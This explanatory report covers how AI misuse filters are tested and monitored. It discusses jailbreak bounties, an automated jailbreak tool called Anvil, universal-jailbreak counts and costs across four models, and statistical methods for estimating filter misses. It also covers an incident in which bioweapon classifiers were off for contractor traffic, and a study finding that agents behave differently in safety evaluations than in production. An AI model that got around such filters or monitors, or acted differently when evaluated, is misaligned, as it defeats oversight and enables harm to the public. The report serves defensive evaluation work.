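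Anthropic points out that two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw. The success rate may therefore overstate the danger in use. Still, the one universal jailbreak proved that such an attack existed for that version. Had every campaign failed, a universal jailbreak could still have existed, no matter how many campaigns were run.

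The failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours in January 2026 is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. If universal jailbreaks turned up once in every 3,700 hours on average, as in the public demonstration, there would still be a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The standard for a successful attack also differed. For the older designs, Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks that drew at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers to all eight questions. For the new system, they report that no attack drew comparable detail, and an attack that met the older standard could fall short of this one.

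They also compared systems by how often attackers found a "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, or about half as many per query. With counts this small, luck could explain the difference. If the two designs were equally strong, the newer one would still do at least this well about 25% of the time, even if every discovery were independent. The January 2026 system had the lowest rate of any tested.

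All these results apply only to attackers like those who took part. Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate two-stage filter and reported that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed.

### A stronger attacker on the same filters

Anthropic later compared human attackers with an automated tester, Anvil, on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as using Anthropic's model Claude to search for jailbreaks autonomously. The human attacks came from bounty programmes that Anthropic ran between April and September 2026, and Anvil was given the same eight questions. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports that Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier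 and matched it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

The 24 pairings are not independent, since they involve only eight questions and related classifiers. Still, a result this one-sided means that the bounties greatly understated what an attacker could find. 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's technical account, describes one bounty in which people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe failure on only one of the eight questions, with weaker failures on three others. Without Anvil's results, a reader could have taken this as good evidence that the classifiers protected the other questions well.

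In cybersecurity, outside experts attempted 22 of 24 combinations of a task and a guarded model, and reported 11 successes. Anthropic did not count nine of these because it found that they had relied on other models with weaker safeguards or none. Anvil succeeded in all 24, and took between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first break. Excluding the nine cases is right for judging whether the guarded model's safeguards failed, but they still matter for judging how much the safeguards reduce harm, because a real attacker can use any model.

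A clean result is also stronger evidence when the automated attacker is better. Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous best system on a similar budget. Anvil completed at least 43 of the 49 tasks the older system failed. According to 凤凰网, Anvil also tends to succeed more often when a stronger model drives it, so a filter that withstands this year's version may not withstand next year's. Outsiders cannot easily run the same attack with Claude, because its ordinary safeguards stopped 97% of Anvil's sessions when Anthropic turned them on.

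Human attackers remain useful alongside automated ones. Claude sorted samples of attacks by people and by Anvil, an automated attacker, into 54 kinds. Both used 30 of these kinds, people alone used 18, and Anvil alone used 6. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate catches, and the same method gives an estimate of how many kinds of attack exist. Anvil found 30 of the 48 kinds that people found, or 62.5%. If its 36 kinds are also 62.5% of all kinds, there are about 58 in total, and both missed about four.

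That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes the two searches were independent. Researchers could give Anvil starting ideas, and a model trained on human writing tends to produce the same attacks as people. Both make the overlap larger than it would be if the searches were independent, and neither side's samples would reveal a kind of attack that is hard for both to find.

### Random and expert attacks on four models

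Developers' results are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own questions and definitions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2026, using the same attacks on models from four companies. Each attack combined components from a set of 67. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker chose another 500. FAR.AI tested complete systems, so a refusal could come from the model or its filters.

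The researchers first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields, such as biology and cybersecurity. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 more. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attempts |
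|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues say the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. The expert made half as many attempts, so the hit rate rose even more than the count for both models, to 12 times the random-search rate for Grok 4.5 and 26 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random attempts were therefore a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker would succeed. They did find the same weak points, since random and expert attacks did best in the same fields.

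The components can form more than 100 million attacks. Finding no successes in 1,000 attempts puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. If every attack had been equally likely to be drawn, up to 300,000 of 100 million could be universal jailbreaks. But Timm and colleagues spread their draws evenly over 23 main strategies, which do not all have the same number of variants. The 0.3% bound therefore applies only to the success rate of their sampling method, and more than 300,000 attacks could work.

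Attacks that share a strategy may also fail together, so a cautious reader could count each strategy as one trial. If the 23 strategies were a random sample, the chance that another strategy, tried in as many variants, would produce a universal jailbreak could be as high as 12%.

The clean results are more informative because the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which act as positive controls. A model as weak as Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed hundreds of times, so the test shows that neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol is that weak against these attacks. It provides much less evidence about a small weakness that the expert's choices happened to miss, and one person made all 500 choices.

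The automatic grader could also have hidden a successful attack. On 600 responses that people labelled, it missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and would not count as universal. For the two weaker models, the labelled sample was balanced between responses the grader had flagged and ones it had not. If flagged responses are rarer in the full test, the grader missed an even larger share of the successes there.

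The danger that the grader missed successful attacks seems smaller for the models with clean results. People checked 200 randomly chosen responses from the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no missed successes.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because these cost too much to run at that scale, though they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest systems. Anvil, which does adapt, found severe failures in Anthropic's production biology classifiers in the same year. A clean result in the FAR.AI test is compatible with Anvil's findings even if both tested the same classifiers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also reports automated attacks on Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. It measures success on individual requests, so its results cannot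 confirm or contradict FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks.

### The cost of breaking a filter

If a determined attacker can eventually break most filters, it may be more useful to ask how much a break costs. Timm and colleagues estimate the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search as the product of four quantities:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

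Suppose an attacker tries each candidate attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and otherwise tests it on 95 more. These 103 requests are enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. Suppose also that an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the first step, and one candidate in 50 is universal. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, and spends 17.5 × 50 × $0.02 = $17.50 on average to find a universal attack. The cost is higher if the successful candidates are mostly versions of the same idea, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

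FAR.AI's headline costs of breaking each system are $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for the other two. The ranking stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, but the amounts changed. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, while the full method gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the first step. The measure is therefore better for ranking systems than for deciding whether a particular attacker could afford to break one.

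The $14,000 figure is harder to interpret than the lower ones, because nobody found a universal jailbreak at that price. Timm and colleagues calculated it from the highest success rate compatible with a test that had no successes. Every combination of model and field without a success gets the same figure, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure reflects the size of the test more than the strength of the filter, and a larger test with no successes would raise it even if the filter stayed the same.

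Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. But their formula estimates an average cost, and some attackers would spend less by luck. If the average cost of a random search were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed for less than $1,420. An attacker using a better method than random search might also spend much less on average.

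Money is a poor unit for comparing filters over time. If a company halved the price of using its model, the estimated cost of breaking its filter would also halve, although the filter would be no weaker. The estimate also leaves out the attacker's labour and the cost of building FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI says the figures describe how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

Counting attempts avoids some of these problems. Anthropic had Anvil perform the same cybersecurity tasks with the target model's safeguards on and off, and 凤凰网 reports that the safeguards increased the number of messages needed by up to 28 times. The runs without safeguards serve as a control, and a change in prices would not affect the comparison. For a different filter, which stops models from revealing their hidden reasoning, Anthropic measured how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions succeeded.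 The number for Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 2,631 with an early version of the filter to 9,003 with the current one. Developers can use this count to measure improvement even when every version eventually fails.

But an attacker can reuse a break without paying to find it again. If he spends $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and sends 1,000 forbidden requests with it, the search costs him $14 per request, plus the ordinary price of using the model. Anyone he shares it with pays nothing for the search. The harm the break allows then depends on how quickly the developer notices it and repairs the filter.

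## What checks on a filter in use can show

To notice a break, a developer has to check the filter while people are using it. These checks cover real requests in their real proportions, which no test set is guaranteed to do. But real requests arrive without labels, and forbidden ones are usually so rare that a reviewer who reads exchanges at random will almost never find one the filter missed.

### Why reviewing blocked exchanges does not reveal misses

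Suppose a system handles 10 million exchanges a day. The policy forbids 100 of them, of which the filter blocks 95 and misses 5. It also blocks 5,000 permitted exchanges. Reviewers who read 1,000 of the 5,095 blocked exchanges will find about 19 that the policy forbids and 981 that it permits. They can then estimate that the filter made about 5,000 false blocks that day. Almost all of the 10 million exchanges are permitted, so dividing by that total gives a false-block rate of about 0.05%.

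The same review gives no information about misses. If the policy had forbidden 1,000 exchanges that day and the filter had missed 905 of them, a miss rate of 90.5% instead of 5%, it could still have blocked the same 5,095, and the reviewers would have read the same texts. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors follow up a positive test with a more reliable examination but usually send patients with negative tests home, so the cases the test missed don't appear in the records. Users' complaints are biased in the same way, because people complain when a filter blocks them by mistake but have no reason to report getting forbidden help.

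Verification bias can make a poor filter look excellent. Suppose a filter catches 95 forbidden exchanges and misses 905, and an outsider reports one of the misses. The developer now knows of 96 forbidden exchanges, and the filter caught 95 of them, so its recall appears to be 99%.

Spot-checking the exchanges that the filter passed is unlikely to find a miss when misses are rare. With 5 misses among almost 10 million passed exchanges, a spot check of 1,000 has a 0.05% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, reviewers would have to label about 6 million exchanges drawn from many days of traffic, which would take 16 years at 1,000 a day. They would also be reading private conversations, almost all of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

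A clean spot check is very weak evidence that a filter works. If reviewers find no misses in 1,000 passed exchanges, the upper confidence bound on the share of passed exchanges that are forbidden is 0.3%, which could mean 30,000 misses a day. The filter catches 95 a day, so the result is compatible with it missing 99.7% of forbidden exchanges.

### Labelling more of the likely misses

Reviewers can find more misses with the same number of labels if they look where misses are common. The filter's own scores are a guide, since an exchange that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near zero. The method is importance sampling applied to live traffic:

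1. Sort the passed exchanges into bands by score.
2. Label a random sample from each band, taking a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and record each share.
3. Divide the number of misses found in each band by the share labelled, and add up the results.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and reviewers label 1,000 passed exchanges a day for 30 days.

| Score | Passed per day | Labelled per day | Misses per day | Misses found in 30 days, on average | Each one counts as |
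|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2,000 | 800 | 4 | 48 | 2.5 |
| Below 0.3 | 9,992,905 | 200 | 1 | 0.0006 | about 50,000 |

Counting each of the 48 misses in the upper band as 2.5 gives 120, or 4 a day, which is the true number. A plain random sample of 30,000 exchanges would have had only a 1.5% chance of containing any miss.

As in the two-language example, the estimate is weakest where reviewers sample lightly. They will almost certainly find no misses in the lower band and report 4 misses a day instead of 5, but the 6,000 clean labels from that band are compatible with about 5,000 misses a day. Finding a single miss there, or mislabelling one item as a miss, would raise the estimate to about 1,670 a day.

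The method depends on the filter's misses having high scores. If a filter doesn't recognise a kind of request at all, it will give those requests low scores. These misses are the most worrying because the filter may miss every request of that kind. Developers can reduce this risk by using other information besides scores to form bands. For example, people often rephrase requests that the filter blocks, so exchanges that pass shortly after a block on the same account should have their own band.

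Every passed exchange must also have a known chance of selection. Developers often label live data to retrain the classifier rather than to measure its misses. OpenAI, for example, builds the training data for its moderation model partly through active learning, which selects the examples a model is likely to learn most from. Labels collected this way can't be used to calculate a miss rate unless the developer recorded how likely each item was to be selected.

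### Comparing the filter with a second detector

A second detector can find misses that the filter scored near zero. It might be a larger language model that is too slow to screen exchanges before users see them but can process the transcripts overnight. Reviewers then label every exchange that either the filter or the second detector flagged. The counts below are invented and cover one day.

| | Second detector flagged | Second detector did not flag | Total |
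|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, filter blocked | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| Forbidden, filter missed | 4 | unknown | unknown |

The second detector found 80 forbidden exchanges, of which the filter had missed 4, or 5%. If those 80 are typical of all forbidden exchanges, the 95 that the filter caught are 95% of the total, so the total would be 100. The filter and the second detector together found 99, so both would have missed one. This method is called capture-recapture, and it also produced the earlier estimate of about 58 kinds of attack.

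One day's counts are too small to give a precise miss rate. With 4 misses out of 80, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 12%. After a month at the same rate, with 120 misses out of 2,400, it would run from about 4% to 6%. If the second detector wrongly flags one permitted exchange in 10,000, reviewers have at most about 6,100 exchanges a day to label, including those that the filter blocked. This labeling is necessary because counting twenty permitted exchanges a day as forbidden would turn 4 misses out of 80 into 24 out of 100.

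The estimate also assumes that the two detectors miss requests independently. Suppose people send another 100 forbidden requests in slang that neither detector recognizes. The counts in the table and the estimated miss rate of 5% stay the same, but the filter now misses 105 of 200 forbidden requests, or 52.5%. Detectors trained on similar data are likely to miss the same requests, so the method can show that a filter misses too much but not that it misses little.

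A second way of detecting harmful content is more useful when it works very differently from the filter. Reports from victims are a good second source for harassment, since whether someone reports a threat has little to do with how a classifier scored it. People are unlikely to report a successful request for help with a weapon, so the second source for that content will usually be another classifier.

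### Sending known forbidden requests through the live system

Testers can send their own forbidden requests instead of searching for existing ones. They write new requests that people have checked against the policy, send them from accounts that the software treats like any customer's, and look up each request in the filter's records to see whether the filter scored and blocked it. They need the records because the model may refuse a request by itself even when the filter is not running.

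Estimating a low miss rate this way takes as many requests as it does before release, and the result again applies only to requests like the ones sent. But testers can detect a complete failure with very few. Suppose users reach a system by 40 routes, such as the app, document uploads and the programming interface, and the filter blocks 95% of the test requests. If testers send four requests a day by each route, 160 in total, and raise an alarm when all four on any route get through, they will notice within a day if the filter is disconnected from a route. With a working filter, false alarms would occur about once in 11 years, provided its misses are independent.

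How often a filter in use is checked matters more than the size of each test. If the whole filter stops working at a random time, a monthly check finds the fault after 15 days on average, when about 1,500 forbidden requests have gone through unfiltered. A daily check finds it after about 50 such requests.

The test must not change how the system behaves. If the developer's software exempts test accounts from blocking, the test measures a system that no customer uses. If the developer trains the filter on requests it has blocked, the filter will gradually learn the test requests. If the filter is a language model, or if testers count the main model's own refusals, a request that looks artificial may also be treated differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models working as agents on long tasks, and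 all six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its results substantially. The study tested agents, not filters, but it suggests that an artificial test can make a system look worse as well as better.

### What developers publish about filters in use

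Published results for filters in use are mostly about what the filters caught. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published on 16 November for its classifier of child sexual abuse images goes further than most. It has separate sections for offline evaluation, on a labelled collection, and online evaluation, on images that people upload.

The online evaluation compared the new classifier with OpenAI's existing tool. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flags by 48%, that it would still catch about as many abusive images, and that each flag was about twice as likely to be correct. The last figure follows from the other two, because if total flags fall from 100 to 52 and the number of correct flags stays the same, the share of correct flags rises by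 a factor of 1.92.

This comparison is good evidence that reviewers will have less to read, but it doesn't show the miss rate. The result would be the same whether each tool found 60 of 100 abusive images or 95. Publishing the number of images that both tools found would help in estimating the miss rate. If each tool found 60 images and 50 of those were the same, capture-recapture would give an estimate of 72 abusive images in total, 12 of them missed by each tool. Two tools from one company probably share some weaknesses, so both estimates would probably be too low.

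Three early users also reported results to OpenAI, Newsroom America's source. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and invideo AI banned a user in one of every four flagged cases. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. Only the 90% figure measures recall, and it excludes any cases that SafetyKit's earlier methods missed, so its value depends on how SafetyKit found the cases.

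The first two percentages don't show how the services rank or whether the classifier worked better on one of them. Confirming an image is different from banning a user, and the share of correct flags also depends on how common abusive images are. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. Among a million uploads with 100 abusive images, it makes 90 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so 47% are correct. With only 10 abusive images in the million, it makes 9 correct flags and still about 100 wrong ones, so 8% are correct. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) makes the related point that the comparison with the older tool, which used images uploaded to ChatGPT, may come out differently on other services.

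Labelled images revealed a weakness that flagged uploads could not have shown. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Its miss rate was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high for the first group as for the others. If two groups had equal numbers of abusive images and the signal caught 61.3% of one and 90.3% of the other, the first group would make up 40% of the correct flags. A reviewer who saw only flagged images could not tell from them that the group's share should have been 50%.

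Rodriguez and colleagues also require the test set to be realistic. The images came from past cases that OpenAI accessed through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit that collects reports of such material. Someone had already found each image, so the collection probably has too few of the kinds that both people and software tend to miss. OpenAI can't easily fill that gap with its own test images because possessing such material is a crime in most countries.

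Buyers have few other classifiers to compare it with. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market that detect new abuse images, and two products make up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms disclose using. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the other developers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products have the same disparity. The small market also makes it harder for a platform to find an independent second detector.

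Counts of reports are more common. Anthropic's transparency page lists 15,079 child-safety reports for January to June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. If the classifier's count doubled in the next half-year, readers could not tell whether the classifier had improved or people had uploaded more abuse images.

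A company that uses both hash matching and a classifier could estimate the classifier's miss rate by running it on the images that hash matching catches. Those are forbidden images that real users sent, so the share the classifier failed to flag would be its miss rate on known material. The rate on new images would probably be higher, particularly if the classifier was trained on the known ones.

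### Traffic that never reaches the filter

A developer can study a filter's scores closely and still overlook that the filter is switched off for some users, because it produces no scores for exchanges it never receives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes such a case from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

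The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the people who review flagged exchanges saw none of this traffic. Score-based sampling would have missed it too, because the traffic had no scores. An alarm for a sudden drop in blocks would also have missed it, because the filter had never run on this traffic, so there was no drop.

To assess the damage, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or one for every 111,000 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same platforms. Another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers, leaving 62 that came from neither source.

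The count of 62 is reassuring only if the scan missed little. The scan was done by a language model and has its own unknown miss rate, and a scan that judges what people wrote could overlook a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. If Anthropic has records of which conversations in the deliberate exercises sought forbidden help, the share of those that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged would estimate the scan's recall, at least for the kinds of request used in the exercises.

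Anthropic could not rely on the contractors' honesty instead. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Constantin reports that Anthropic thinks a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors before April 2026.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic rated the overall biological risk as low but not negligible, and that its main worry about the episode was that similar gaps may exist. Thezvi agrees, and would suspect that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had found a way around them instead of through them. A second incident in the same report supports that suspicion, in which a few contractors obtained an access key to the model Claude Mythos Preview that let them hold unrestricted conversations. In that case Anthropic could review the logs, and judged the risk low.

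Automated reviews of old transcripts can miss real incidents. Thezvi also describes the monitoring that Anthropic uses to look for misconduct by its own models. Its second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. A review can also miss incidents because the developer didn't include the relevant transcripts in the search. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set of transcripts involving internet access that the search had left out. These contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

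A developer can find a gap like the one on the feedback platforms by comparing, for each route, the number of exchanges the model answered with the number the filter scored. The two numbers should match, but on those platforms they would have differed by about 400,000 a day. The number of answers has to come from separate records, such as those used for billing or storage, because the flag also switched off the filter's own logging. This check requires no labels or forbidden requests. It would not detect a filter that scores every exchange but ignores the result, so it is still worth sending known forbidden requests, including from contractors' and employees' accounts.

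### When the evidence expires

Even sound evidence about a filter covers only one version of it, used with one model, and the users and attackers at the time the evidence was collected. A change in any of these can make some results out of date while leaving others valid.

| What changed | What still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered | Upper bounds on the miss rate | False blocks |
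| Threshold raised | Upper bounds on the false-block rate | Misses and attack campaigns |
| Classifier retrained | Nothing about its verdicts | Misses for each kind of content, false blocks, altered requests and attack campaigns |
| Model behind the filter replaced | The input filter's verdicts on the same requests | The output filter, and attack campaigns on the whole system |
| New users, languages or features | Miss rates for kinds of content already tested | The mix of traffic, any new kinds of content and every new route |
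| Attackers improved | Miss rates on fixed sets of requests | Attack campaigns |

The first two rows take the least work to address. If the testers kept the scores from earlier tests, they can calculate both error rates at the new threshold without running the filter again. Retraining changes the scores, so the old ones are useful only for finding requests on which the old and new versions of the filter disagree.

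Replacing the model can change how much harm a filter's misses do, as well as how replies are worded. An input filter that misses 1% of weapons requests will miss the same 1% when the new model is more capable, but the new model's answers to those requests may be good enough to use. A developer who accepted that miss rate because the old model's answers were poor has to reconsider it, even though every test of the input filter would give the same result.

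A filter's overall miss rate can change when the mix of traffic changes, even if its miss rate for each kind of request stays the same. The filter in the earlier example missed 2 of 90 insults and 8 of 10 weapons requests, or 10% overall. If weapons requests grew to half of the forbidden traffic, the same filter would miss 41%. The developer can calculate this from a new estimate of the mix, without retesting the filter. Requests in a new language would require new tests, because there is no earlier miss rate for them to reweight.

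The test evidence for OpenAI's text moderation model has aged even though the model hasn't changed. In June 2026, OpenAI issued a document about the model with results from tests run on 26 September 2024, the model's release date. OpenAI notes that these tests do not cover more recent datasets. The scores should still be right for the texts tested, but they are weaker evidence of how the model handles what people have written since. OpenAI also tests the model on data from its own services, but the scores in the document come only from public data, so a reader can't see how performance on live traffic has changed.

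Stronger attackers can make evidence outdated even when the developer changes nothing and ordinary traffic stays the same, as Anvil did with the results of Anthropic's bounties. Developers can schedule new campaigns for when a stronger attacker becomes available, and also run that attacker against an old version of the filter that is known to be breakable. If it breaks the old version much faster than its predecessor did, earlier failures to break the current filter should count as weaker evidence, even before the new campaigns finish.

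## What standard a filter's evidence should meet

A developer who has run all these tests has several kinds of evidence: miss rates on several sets of prompts, a count of failed attacks, a review of live traffic and often separate results for a second filter. Whoever decides whether to rely on the filter needs a single claim, and the developer has to argue from the evidence to that claim. A common mistake in such arguments is to assume that two filters fail independently.

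### Why multiplying two miss rates gives the wrong answer

Suppose a system has two filters, either of which can block a request, and each misses 5% of forbidden requests. Multiplying the rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.25%, which is correct only if the second filter misses 5% of the forbidden requests that the first one missed.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the same assumption on conventional software. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the answers against a well-tested 28th version. Of the 27, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed.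 If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255.

Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together 0.3 times. But program 20 failed on all 323 inputs where program 8 failed, so adding it as a backup would have prevented none of those failures. Program 14 failed 1,368 times, more often than program 20, but on only 26 of the inputs where program 8 failed. It would have been a much better backup, which nobody could have known from the individual failure rates.

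About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. For example, four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones. They caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Some advocates of the multi-version method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

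Two filters can fail together for the same reason, even if they share no code or training data. In the invented example below, both perform poorly on slang, and their misses are independent within each row.

| Forbidden requests | Share of total | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| In slang | 10% | 41% | 16.8% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.7% |

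The pair misses 1.7% of forbidden requests, almost seven times the 0.25% that multiplication gives. If the filters' miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is 0.3, and the second term accounts for most of the total. A developer can avoid estimating ρ by running both filters on the same requests and counting those that pass both. Bounding the joint miss rate at 0.25% takes 1,197 forbidden requests with no joint misses, but in this example about 20 would pass both filters. Testing the second filter on the first one's misses would also expose the problem, because the second filter would miss 34% of them instead of 5%.

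Testing two filters separately shows only that together they miss no more than the better one does alone. Their false blocks can add up. If each filter blocks 1% of permitted requests, the pair may block up to 2%.

None of this is an argument against using several filters. Timm and colleagues recommend screening a model's inputs, reasoning and outputs, and compare the layers to an aircraft that can land after one engine fails. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

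### The safety case as a form of argument

A filter is usually one of several safeguards, and some of the others, such as banning accounts, have no miss rate to combine with the filter's. Developers can bring together the evidence for these safeguards in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The writer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Some safety cases argue that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, but a case that relies on a filter has to argue that the filter prevents the harm.

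Dividing the claim into steps shows which rest on tests and which on opinion. It also shows how doubt accumulates. If a case has ten necessary steps and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are right could be as low as 50%. Kaur suggests also calculating the most that each piece of evidence could shift a reader's belief. A case would then be unsound if its stated confidence exceeded what all its evidence together could support. Kaur isn't sure this would work for real cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

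### A published case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete safety case for a hypothetical developer. Its main claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold T. The safeguards include input and output classifiers, training to refuse, identity checks and account bans.

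The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how many hours each member needs to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Bans would interrupt the test, so instead of enforcing them, the developer tells the attackers when a ban would have happened and adds the time a separate team needed to get a new account. The result is a total in hours, so the developer doesn't have to multiply the safeguards' failure rates.

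A risk model then uses the red team's hours to estimate harm. It assumes that people make the same requests as they would without safeguards, but more slowly. Suppose 100 novices attempt to cause large-scale harm in a year. Ninety give up after 30 days, and 10 persist for 90. The red team finds that getting 30 days' worth of help past the safeguards takes an extra 60 days. A novice who persists for 90 days therefore gets only as much help as he would have got in 30 days without safeguards.

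| Assistant | Chance of success within 30 days | Chance of success within 90 days | Expected successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Unguarded | 2% | 6% | 2.4 |
| Guarded | 0% | 2% | 0.2 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.1 successes and the unguarded one adds 2.3. Multiplying each number by the damage one success would do gives the added harm to compare with T. These numbers depend on how long people would persist, which experts estimate. If 30 of the 100 novices would persist for 90 days, the successes added by the guarded assistant would triple to 0.3, with no change in the red team's results.

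Experts' opinions also support other steps, as a simplified outline of the case shows.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one known path | Experts' assessment of tests of the model's abilities |
| The test requests resemble those that misusers would send | Experts' assessment |
| The red team is at least as capable as the misusers | Members' credentials, pay for success, and access to information about the safeguards |
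| The risk model does not underestimate the harm | Experts' assessment |
| The developer will correct any dangerous weakness within a month | Written policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month in the fifth row is arbitrary. They support it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard, and the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. The three months depend on the simulation's settings, and the reasoning doesn't apply to harms that someone could cause within days. Clymer and colleagues call the whole risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they still consider it more useful than no model.

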